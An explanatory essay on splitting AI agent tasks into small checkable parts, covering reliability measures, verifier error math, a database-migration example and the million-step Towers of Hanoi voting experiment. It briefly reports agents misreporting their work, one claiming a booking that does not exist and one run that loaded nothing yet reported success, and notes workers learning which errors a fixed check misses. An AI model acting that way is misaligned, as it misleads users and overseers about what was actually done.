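# Does splitting tasks into small checkable parts make AI agents more reliable, and how is a good split recognised?

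## What it means to split a task into small checkable parts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and chooses its next action, often over many turns. Each action can change files or records that later actions rely on, so mistakes "can propagate and compound" (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). A common remedy is to divide a long task into pieces small enough for a person or program to check each result before the next piece uses it.

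A decomposition divides a task into subtasks and specifies how they depend on one another and how their results are combined. A list of subtasks alone is not a decomposition. Granularity is how finely a decomposition divides the task, from leaving it whole to separating every step. An atomic subtask is one that the designer treats as the smallest useful unit, with one objective and one result that somebody can judge by itself. The designer decides what counts as atomic, so one engineer may treat copying a table as a single subtask while another divides it into forty, one for each column.

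The four recurring roles are a decomposer, which proposes the decomposition; a worker, which carries out a subtask; an orchestrator, which hands out the subtasks and collects the results; and a verifier, which judges each result. One model can fill all four roles, and a person can fill any of them. Anthropic describes code-based verifiers as fast, cheap and objective but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes model-based verifiers as flexible but variable from run to run, and human verifiers as slow and expensive but the standard for calibrating models. A false acceptance occurs when a verifier passes a wrong result. This can easily happen if the verifier judges the agent's closing message when what matters is the state of the world. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

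Reliability here means how consistently a system gets a task right over repeated runs, as distinct from whether it can ever do so. Two measures keep these apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3) and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). For n recorded runs with c successes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Seven successes in ten runs give a pass@3 of 119/120 and a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%. The formulas assume that every run starts from the same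 reset state. If an agent moves half a database and the database isn't restored, the next run is a different task.

The measures differ widely even for strong models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.5% pass@1 and 47.5% pass^20 for Claude Opus 5 on 507 business workflows. A high pass@k also does little to help a user who has no verifier to pick out the run that worked.

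People who split tasks generally want an agent to be reliable in the narrow sense of getting the right result every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, dividing it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and bounded harm, all kept separate from capability. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score on the paper's measure of outcome consistency, because it behaves the same way on every run.

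### An example: moving customer records

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customers' records and invoices from an old database to a new one. A sensible way to split the task might look like this.

| | Subtask | Depends on | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map each old field to a new field | – | Every old field has a destination, or a stated reason for leaving it out |
| 2 | Create the new tables | 1 | The tables exist, with the planned field types and keys |
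| 3 | Copy the customers, rewriting dates as year-month-day | 2 | Row counts match; every date has the new format |
| 4 | Copy the invoices | 3 | Row counts and total amounts match; every amount is a number; every invoice points to an existing customer |
| 5 | Connect the billing software | 4 | A sample of invoices opens without an error |

The dependencies between tasks come from the data. Invoices must come after customers because each invoice row refers to a customer row. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) formalises this for migrations between two database systems, Oracle and PostgreSQL. Each task lists its source code, type, dependencies, complexity, risk, required context and acceptance criteria, and the dependencies form a directed graph. Tasks that do not depend on one another are placed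 in the same phase and can run in parallel. The framework split one collection of 116 files into 1,037 units across four phases. It merges procedures that call each other in a circle into one work item, because they cannot be put in an order that would let them be done separately. Dependencies can therefore limit how small the parts can be, regardless of how finely someone wants to split the task.

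These are ordinary checks, and Google Cloud's *Validate your data migration* recommends comparing much the same things: schema mappings, row counts, randomly selected rows, column statistics (sums, averages, minimums and maximums), and a hash of each row (a short fingerprint of its contents). *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) notes that agents restructuring a database may miss some columns of a wide table, or judge a whole table obsolete and leave it out. The check on subtask 1 also addresses these failures.

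Suppose the firm has a German branch. The old database held that branch's invoices in euros and all the others in dollars. The invoice table had no currency field, because the old billing software worked out the currency from the branch code. The new billing software treats every amount as dollars. The agent copies 1,000 as 1,000, so a customer who owed 1,000 euros now owes 1,000 dollars. The row counts match, every amount is a number, and every date has the right format. The averages, maximums, hashes and totals also agree, because the digits are the same. The totals check would even have rejected the work of an agent that converted the euros correctly.

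A currency check is easy to write once somebody has thought of currencies. The trouble is that every subtask met its own description and the migration was still wrong. The missing property is sufficiency, which holds when correct results for all the subtasks, put together as planned, give a correct result for the whole task. (Dates have a smaller version of the same problem. An agent can read 03/04/2026 as 3 April or as 4 March, and either reading gives a well-formed date.)

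The checks are still useful. *Schemas That Hold* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose how to load scientific tables into a database, ordinary code tests each proposal with 39 types of check, and a person approves the result. The researchers ran it five times on each of five biomedical datasets. Ten of the 25 first proposals failed a check before the system had created any table. Automatic repair fixed nine of them, and the reviewer fixed the tenth with a one-line edit. At least one of the faulty designs would have loaded without any error. It identified people by subject number, although the same numbers recurred across seven groups of patients.

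A general-purpose coding agent, given the same folders and no such checks, preserved every value it loaded. But only 17 of its 25 runs produced a database that enforced the keys and links between tables, and one run loaded nothing and still reported success. Part of that difference may come from the prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to enforce constraints.

Rankothge and colleagues write that their verifier caught every failure, but they counted only proposals that failed one of the 39 types of check, so errors outside those types could not appear in the count. On one dataset, no check required a separate table of persons, and the reviewer had to ask for one in all five runs. The researchers also planted nine errors in the data, including a duplicated row, a blanked identifier and a sample with two conflicting labels, and none got through silently. None of the nine involved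 units or currencies.

### Four claims in one

The case for small checkable parts bundles together four claims, and each can be true or false whatever the others are:

- Smaller steps are easier, so a worker gets each of them wrong less often.
- Small results are easier to check than large ones.
- The checks stop errors before later steps build on them.
- The parts add up to the whole.

The claim about easier steps can fail, even though it seems the most obvious, because splitting a task removes context along with difficulty. A worker that only copies the invoice table has less to get wrong, but it never sees the branch table, the only place where the currency was visible. A worker doing the entire migration might have noticed it. Whether the lost context matters more than the reduced difficulty presumably varies from task to task.

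Similarly, a check can be easy but miss what matters. Counting rows is far easier than judging a data migration, partly because a row count settles a much smaller question. Making the parts small makes them easier to check, but doesn't ensure that the checks test for what could go wrong.

A check that runs after the billing software has sent out invoices is too late to stop an error in them, and a verifier that often accepts wrong results stops few errors even when it runs on time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines verifier coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines. This measure ignores how good the checks were, and in the currency example it is 100%. A single overall figure can also mislead, because many repetitions of an easy check can hide a requirement that nobody tested, so the paper recommends a separate figure for each type of requirement.

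Engineers have a fairly exact account of one way that parts can each meet their own requirements and still fail together. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) treat each component of a system as having a contract, which guarantees a certain output if the component's assumptions about its surroundings hold. A new component can meet its own requirement but break a neighbour's assumption, and the neighbour's guarantee then no longer applies. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a requirement that covers only the component's own mission allows designs that break the system. Unit tests that replace the neighbours with ideal stand-ins cannot expose such designs, however many are run, because an ideal stand-in has no assumption to break and no error to pass on.

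Their test case is a simulated warehouse robot that must keep 0.40 m away from a worker crossing its path and then stop at a dock. Only the controller that sets speed and turning varies. Of 384 candidate designs, 112 met the mission-only requirement, but 88 of those were unsafe when the neighbouring components performed at the worst level their contracts allow. The researchers wrote another controller as a probe, and it passed every mission-only test even though it made the robot spin faster than the positioning component could tolerate just before stopping. In all nine simulated runs, the robot stopped 0.26 m from the dock while its position estimate showed it docked.

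The remedy in Damera and colleagues is to compute the component's requirement from the contracts around it. As long as the environment and the neighbours keep their side, the component must deliver

φ ∧ α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₖ,

where φ is the mission and each α is something a neighbour assumes. A stricter version, written in terms of what the controller can actually observe, admitted 12 of the 384 designs, and all 12 were safe. The strictness has a cost: in one variant with slower perception, 12 of 288 designs were safe and the requirement admitted none of them. For the invoices, the new billing software's assumption that amounts are in dollars would become an α on subtask 4, and the faulty copy would fail. But somebody has to have written that assumption down, and in most offices nobody has.

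### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have long used this method, which they call divide and conquer. Merge sort, a standard example, sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half the same way, and merging the two. If both halves are sorted correctly, the result is provably correct, because merging two sorted lists always yields a sorted list. Most work that people give to agents has no such proof that correct parts will combine into a correct whole.

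AI-safety researchers, by contrast, became interested in splitting tasks because they wanted people to be able to supervise systems whose work they could not judge as a whole, a problem known as scalable oversight. One proposal, factored cognition, was to break hard questions into pieces that a limited overseer could handle.

Prompting methods brought decomposition to language models in 2022 and 2023, and *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. Chain-of-thought prompting got a model to write out intermediate steps, least-to-most prompting had it list simpler subproblems, and self-ask had it pose and answer its own sub-questions before the main one. These prompts are mostly obsolete now that models produce such steps unprompted, but the weaknesses described in the survey are less dated. A model that decomposes a task may skip a necessary subtask or add an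 irrelevant one, and in a sequence an early error passes to the later steps. Decompositions written by people vary less, but they cannot adapt to the particular input.

### Contract-first decomposition

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents the strongest current form of the idea. It proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents or people. Its main rule for splitting tasks, "contract-first decomposition", is that a delegator may hand over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task, before any work begins, until each piece can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

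The idea is spreading in research papers and cloud guidance. *DelegateEval* (2026), a November paper on platforms for personal agents, adopts the rule in its discussion of how to split tasks. In *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells customers to give each agent one atomic function, validate its inputs and set a fixed schema for its outputs. AWS reasons that a model's output is partly random, so a narrower job confines the randomness. It also recommends tracking how often outputs fit the schema and testing their meaning. Tests of meaning can catch errors that a schema check misses, such as a euro amount in a dollar column.

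Tomašev and colleagues exempt small tasks from their protocol. Negotiating, writing a contract and verifying a result all take effort, and below a "complexity floor" they can take more than the task is worth. Tasks with low stakes, high certainty and short duration may therefore go straight to execution. This is reasonable for a standalone task, but it works less well with repeated division, which deliberately produces short pieces that look routine, such as copying the invoice table. A delegator who rates the stakes of each piece separately could end up exempting much of a critical task. To avoid this, the delegator would need to rate each piece by the stakes of the whole task.

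The rule also assumes that division eventually reaches something verifiable. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on orchestrating agents for scientific research, proves that repeated division must end if each task yields finitely many subtasks and every subtask ranks lower than its parent task on some whole-number scale of complexity. Without such a scale, division may never end, so it needs a budget or another stopping rule. For example, a letter meant to reassure customers about the migration can be divided into an opening, an explanation and a close, but whether the opening reassures anyone is about as subjective as whether the whole letter does.

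Tomašev and colleagues argue for the rule but do not test it. They accept that verification is fallible and that some errors surface long after a task has closed. To handle disputes, they propose arbitration, deposits and damage to the worker's reputation. They also make each agent in a chain of delegation responsible for everything its subcontractors did. This gives the agent that assembles the pieces a reason to look for a currency error but doesn't show it how to find one.

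## How errors add up across steps and what a check at each step changes

Suppose a task takes n steps, the worker gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ. With a 5% error rate per step (q = 0.95), the worker completes 20 steps without a mistake only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

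Under this formula, splitting a task does not by itself raise the chance of success. If the task is cut into 20 pieces but the same 20 steps remain, the chance of success stays at 36%. Any handovers or joins between the pieces add steps that can fail. Without checks, splitting helps only by making the steps easier, and reaching 90% success on this task would require the error rate per step to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

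*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable problem-solvers, calls this the serial law and proves a version that doesn't assume that steps fail independently. Whole-task success can be no higher than the success rate of the weakest step, and no lower than 1 minus the sum of the step error rates. For 20 steps at 95% each, the whole-task success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is high when errors cluster in a few runs, because further errors in a failed run don't lower the success rate, and low when errors are spread out so that nearly every run contains one.

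Repeated division lowers the chance of success in this model. If each task splits into b pieces and the results are combined correctly with probability c, the probability of success with d levels of division is r(d) = c · r(d−1)ᵇ. In Aksu's example, with b = 3, c = 0.9 and a worker who is right 55% of the time, the probability of success is 15% after one level and 0.3% after two. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that the smallest pieces are no easier than the original task.

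### A check after every step

Now add a verifier that catches a share s of wrong results and wrongly rejects a share f of right ones, and let the worker retry until the verifier accepts. One attempt gives a right result that passes with probability q(1 − f), and a wrong result that passes with probability (1 − q)(1 − s). So an accepted step is right with probability

r = q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − s)],

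and the whole task succeeds with probability rⁿ. Take q = 0.95, f = 0.05 and s = 0.9. Then r = 0.9025/0.9075, or 99.4%, and 20 such steps succeed together about 90% of the time, against 36% unchecked. The denominator is the chance that an attempt passes, so each step takes 1/0.9075 ≈ 1.1 attempts and the task about 22.

The result depends heavily on s, the share of wrong results the verifier catches. If it catches only half of them, the task succeeds about 58% of the time. Rejecting good work does less harm. A verifier that catches 90% of errors but rejects half of all good work gives a success rate of 81%, though the worker then needs 42 attempts across all the steps.

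Aksu writes the same formula in terms of odds. A check multiplies the odds that a result is right by (1 − f)/(1 − s), here 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, so odds of 19 to 1 become about 180 to 1. If the ratio is 1, the check adds nothing, and if it is below 1, retrying until the check accepts a result makes results worse. The totals check in the customer-records migration had a ratio below 1 for the German invoices, so a worker who kept retrying would have discarded good copies until a bad one passed.

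The formula also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts and that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. A second check multiplies the odds by 9.5 again only if it brings new evidence. Aksu proves that checks which reread the same evidence cannot beat the best single judgement of that evidence, which is a reason to doubt a panel of identical models. Independence between steps matters much less once good checks are in place. When r is 99.4%, the serial law's limits for 20 steps narrow to 89% and 99.4%.

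### One check at the end

The verifier could instead judge only the finished result, after the worker has done all 20 steps. If s and f stay the same and q becomes 36%, the unchecked success rate for the whole task, an accepted result is right about 84% of the time. But only 40% of complete attempts pass, and each rejection discards 20 steps, so getting an accepted result takes about 49 steps of work, compared with 22 when every step is checked.

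Here is the same calculation for one or two independent checks, and for a longer task. "Work" counts the worker's steps but not the checking.

| Checking | Right, 20 steps | Work | Right, 100 steps | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 20 | 0.6% | 100 |
| Whole result, once | 84% | 49 | 5% | 952 |
| Whole result, twice | 98% | 61 | 35% | 6,543 |
| Each step, once | 90% | 22 | 58% | 110 |
| Each step, twice | 99% | 23 | 94% | 117 |

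At 20 steps, adding a second check at the end gives higher reliability than checking each step, so under these assumptions checking each step mainly saves work. The saving grows quickly with the number of steps, because a check can only select among results that the worker produces, and at 100 steps fewer than one in 150 complete attempts is right.

Checking also takes work. The 20-step task needs about 22 checks of single steps or about 2.5 checks of the whole result. If every check took the same amount of work, checking only at the end would take less work in total once a check took more than about 1.4 times as much work as a step. A whole result usually takes longer to check than a single step, though.

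Giving both checks the same s and f probably makes the final check look better than it is. If small results are easier to check, and the final check catches only half of the errors while the step checks catch 90%, the comparison is 51% for the final check against 90% for the step checks. But in some tasks the final result is easier to check. A finished program may have a thorough test suite, for example, while an early design decision is hard to judge.

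### The ceiling set by the split

So far we have assumed that if all 20 steps are right, the whole task is right. Let g be the probability that the decomposition is sufficient, meaning that this assumption holds, and suppose that an insufficient one never gives a right result by luck. The task then succeeds with probability g · rⁿ. Even if perfect step checks raise r to 1, the probability of success is only g.

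If one split in five is insufficient (g = 0.8), the 90% above becomes 72%. A worker who does the task undivided avoids this risk, so with these numbers a single check at the end is more reliable than step checks whenever g is below about 94%, though it takes more than twice the work. At g = 0.8, step checks followed by one check of the whole do better than either alone, succeeding about 96% of the time for 31 steps of work. That figure holds only if the final check can recognise an insufficient split and the decomposer draws up a new plan after each rejection, since repeating the migration with the old plan would have produced the same wrong invoices.

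### Does the error rate stay constant?

The chain rule assumes that q is the same at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

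All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would take 69 steps to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Length affected larger models less, and those above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too made more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes.

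This second effect cannot explain the 15-turn result, since a run counted as failed from its first error onwards. It matters more for retries. If a rejected attempt stays in the model's context, the next attempt is more likely to be wrong too, so retries are no longer independent. An orchestrator can avoid this by deleting rejected attempts or handing the step to a new worker. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, a benefit of division that the chain rule omits. This worked because the running total contained everything the next step needed, whereas a worker copying invoices without the branch table lacks information it needs.

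Models trained to reason before answering behaved differently. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the 2025 models tested, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the chain rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, so splitting up a task with steps this simple would prevent few errors.

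Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed, varied how many went into each turn, and found that no turn size was best across models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did well with very small or very large turns and badly with sizes in between. Asking the models to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models until the rechecking filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck.

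The researchers acknowledge that adding numbers is very different from agent work. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled the effect of past errors. These figures are rough because it is often debatable whether a particular step was wrong.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured success on more realistic tasks of different lengths. Its 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing, and are grouped by the time a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (over 120). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times under each of two agent designs, for 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler design, average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium,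 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the chain rule predicts as tasks get longer. They treat a medium task as two short ones in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758⁴ = 33.0% of the long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo should have completed 28.6% of the medium ones, but it completed 12.1%.

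Those two cases are not typical of the paper's results. Six of the ten models fell short of the prediction on medium tasks, but eight of the ten beat it on long tasks, some by less than the margin of error. The average prediction for long tasks is 46%, and the models achieved 50.5%. The multiples of two and four are also guesses. Measured by human working time, a long task equals at least six short ones, and with that multiple the chain rule's predictions would look far too low.

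A better explanation for the shortfall than the paper's is that the steps of longer tasks are harder from the outset. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, and errors hardly have time to accumulate that early. The paper instead attributes the shortfall to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But the chain rule already counts a run as lost at its first error, so further errors in the same run cannot push success below qⁿ. For a given step error rate, clustered errors would raise the success rate.

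The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit for completed subtasks, software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

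Khanal and colleagues also call decomposition the most powerful way to improve reliability. They estimate that dividing very long tasks into short segments would raise the success rate from 79.8% to 92.9% for DeepSeek V3 and from 34.3% to 75.8% for Qwen3 30B, matching each model's rate on short tasks. They didn't run this experiment, and their estimate uses the success rate of one segment for the whole chain. By the chain rule, four independent segments would all succeed 74% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 33% for Qwen3 30B, slightly less often than the undivided task. Getting close to the estimated rates would require some way to catch failed segments. The study tested no proprietary models.

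### A planner that refuses to split

*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) bases an orchestrator's design on the serial law. Because splitting a task can only reduce reliability unless checks restore it, the design follows the principle "check more than you decompose". The planner splits a task only if it is confident that the pieces are independent or cleanly ordered and that a verifier can judge each one. Otherwise, one worker does the whole task and a verifier checks the result.

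Under Tomašev and colleagues' contract-first rule, the delegator would keep dividing the task instead. Maestro Order's answer is easier to follow when a task has no checkable parts. By the table's figures, it is also reasonable at 20 steps but very resource-intensive at 100.

When the planner does split a task, it declares the type of each piece's input and output, and ordinary code confirms that the types fit together before any model runs. The type "amount in US dollars" might catch the euros that the type "number" would let through. The step that joins the pieces has its own verifier, which may catch an insufficient split. The system also estimates how often each verifier wrongly accepts or rejects work, using cases where the correct answer is later known, and relies less on verifiers that get worse. They can get worse because workers optimised against a fixed check tend to learn which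 errors it misses. Where no good verifier exists, the system can use a vote among repeated attempts.

The evidence for all this comes from simulation. A simulated worker that is right 55% of the time reaches 97.8% accuracy after two checks, using an average of 7.4 calls. But the simulation uses the formula's own assumptions of fixed probabilities and independent verifier errors, so the agreement mainly confirms that the code implements the formula. Aksu says these are not measurements of a deployed model. The simulations cover checking, voting and abstaining, but they do not test whether the planner can recognise a clean split, which the whole rule depends on.

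### Claims that no local check can settle

The step-check formula assumes that every check returns a verdict, though the verdict may be wrong. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies the case where every verdict is right but some never arrive. It represents a task as a set of true-or-false claims and a set of checks that each cover a few claims. Agents may abstain on a claim, a check may time out, and messages between agents may get lost.

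One small example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic error in step 3. One agent judges each step, and three further checks test whether groups of steps are consistent: steps 1–3, steps 2–4, and steps 1 and 4. Suppose the agents for steps 1 and 2 report them valid, the agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain, and the check on steps 2–4 times out. The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. The check on steps 1–3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the error must be in step 3, even though the agent assigned to that step could not judge it.

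Agents therefore learn more from a passing check than from a failing one. A pass clears every claim the check covers, whereas a failure identifies the false claim only if all the others are already known to be true. This is another reason to keep checks small, because a failure is easier to trace among two or three claims than among twenty.

Step 3 would stay unresolved if the check on steps 1–3 also timed out, if its verdict were lost, or if the agent for step 2 also abstained. In the last case, the failing check would show only that step 2 or step 3 is wrong, not which one. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a group a certificate-stopping set: a set of unresolved claims in which no check can settle any claim using only what is known outside the set. They prove that the claims left over when the process halts always form the largest such set. Further rounds of messages don't help because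 they add no new information.

For large networks they predict the unresolved share with density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, which recover lost bits from the bits that arrive. Take the textbook case in which each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, and a check can settle a claim only when it knows the other five. Let ε be the share of claims on which the agents abstain, and x the probability that a claim's message to one of its checks is still "unknown". If no checks or messages fail, x changes from one round to the next as

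x → ε · [1 − (1 − x)⁵]².

The other five claims are all known with probability (1 − x)⁵. A claim stays unknown to this check only if its own agent abstained and both of its other checks failed to settle it. In a very large network, x falls to zero when the abstention rate ε is below about 0.43 and stays above zero when ε is higher. A small rise in abstentions across that threshold can therefore leave many claims open in a network that would otherwise settle nearly all of them.

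The effect of losses also depends on where they occur. In one calculation, agents abstained on 40% of claims, and the researchers divided a further 10 percentage points of loss between checks and messages. The share of claims left unresolved was 15% when all of that further loss fell on the checks and 33% when it all fell on the messages. Better verifiers therefore don't make up for unreliable handovers.

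Adding checks aimed at stopping sets can remove them. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that no stopping set of up to k claims remains if, for each such set, some added check can settle at least one of its claims, and the added checks never fail. In the proof example, adding a check on steps 1 and 2 together would be enough. It would pass, which clears step 2, and the failed check would then point to step 3.

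All of these results come from mathematics and simulation, and they leave out false acceptance. A claim counts as correct if it meets the standard the system applies to it, and the German invoices were correct by that standard.

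## Voting on each step and the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment

An orchestrator can check a step without a verifier by giving it to several workers and comparing their answers. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used an extreme form of this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, divides a task into single steps and holds a vote on each one.

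The experiment tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

### One move per worker

Each worker is a fresh call to a language model and makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy, a standard one, is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The worker replies with its move and the resulting position, which goes into the next worker's prompt. A worker therefore has to copy out 20 numbers correctly as well as choose a move.

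MAKER keeps putting the same question to workers until one answer has k more votes than any other. Each answer gives a move and the resulting position, and two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. With k = 3, a step takes three votes if they all agree and at least five if any vote differs.

Before the vote, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or in the wrong format. It does not try to repair these replies, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed in early tests that an overly long or badly formatted reply often meant the worker's reasoning had already gone wrong. The code that reads the replies also rejects any position in which disks 1 to 20 do not each appear exactly once. This check is a small verifier, and writing it required knowledge of the puzzle.

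### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. This mirror image ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Whatever w is, the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Those are the odds that the vote ends correctly, so a step comes out right with probability

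1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and by the chain rule all s steps come out right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For p = 0.998 and 1,048,575 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 4 in a million | 1.5% | 2.1 million |
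| 3 | 8 in a billion | 99.2% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 16 in a trillion | 99.998% | 4.2 million |

Going from k = 2 to k = 3 takes half as many votes again and turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. Each further vote of lead multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), here 499, so it also multiplies by about 499 the number of steps that the system can complete at the same reliability. A lead of four would be enough for roughly 520 million steps at 99%. This is why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient lead is

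k = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉.

Less accurate workers need a longer lead. If p is 0.9, a million steps need a lead of k = 8 for a 90% chance of success. If p is below one half, the odds are below 1, so each vote added to the lead makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

What happens if each worker makes m moves instead of one? Two votes now match only if the whole sequence of moves matches, and a worker gets all m right with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the expected cost of the whole task as

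c · s · k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of generating one step. Because of the pᵐ⁻¹ in the denominator, the cost rises exponentially with m: long sequences rarely agree, so the vote takes longer and longer to settle. At p = 0.998 and a fixed k, runs of 100 moves cost 22% more than single moves. Runs of 1,000 cost about seven times as much, and runs of 10,000 about 490 million times as much.

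These figures are a strong argument against very large pieces, but they give little reason to prefer single moves to runs of ten, which cost only 2% more. The case for single moves would be stronger if p fell over the course of a longer reply. Sinha and colleagues found such a decline in models that answer without reasoning first, and MAKER used a model of that kind.

### The run

Meyerson and colleagues began by measuring how often various models got single moves wrong, using random samples of steps, and then calculated which model could finish the puzzle most cheaply. Small models made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3. (Its short replies were wrong roughly once in a thousand, so the p = 0.998 in the table is a little pessimistic.)

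MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round. The looser rule of accepting the first answer to collect three votes would also have given a perfect solution.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg. Some workers read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. In the resulting position, some of them wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. MAKER counts the move and the position together, so this split their votes between two candidates. Counting moves alone would have combined their votes and made the result closer. Both wrong positions had a larger disk on a smaller one, so a few lines of code that checked for legal positions would have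 rejected them.

Discarding long or badly formatted replies had little effect on the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, but they were rare. The effect on repeated errors was larger. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a million steps should contain at most one or two such cases. There were many more when the system allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded both.

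So errors in this puzzle were not fully independent, and the earlier test of independence had missed this. In that test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no failed step in common. A sample of that size can easily miss rare trouble spots. If one step in 100,000 were hard for the model, the sample would contain no hard step 90% of the time, while the full puzzle would contain about ten.

### The comparison with undivided models

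Meyerson and colleagues took the puzzle from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study by Apple researchers published a few months earlier. The Apple researchers asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to write out the complete list of moves in one reply. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Near the point of collapse, the models also reasoned less, although they were well below their output limit.

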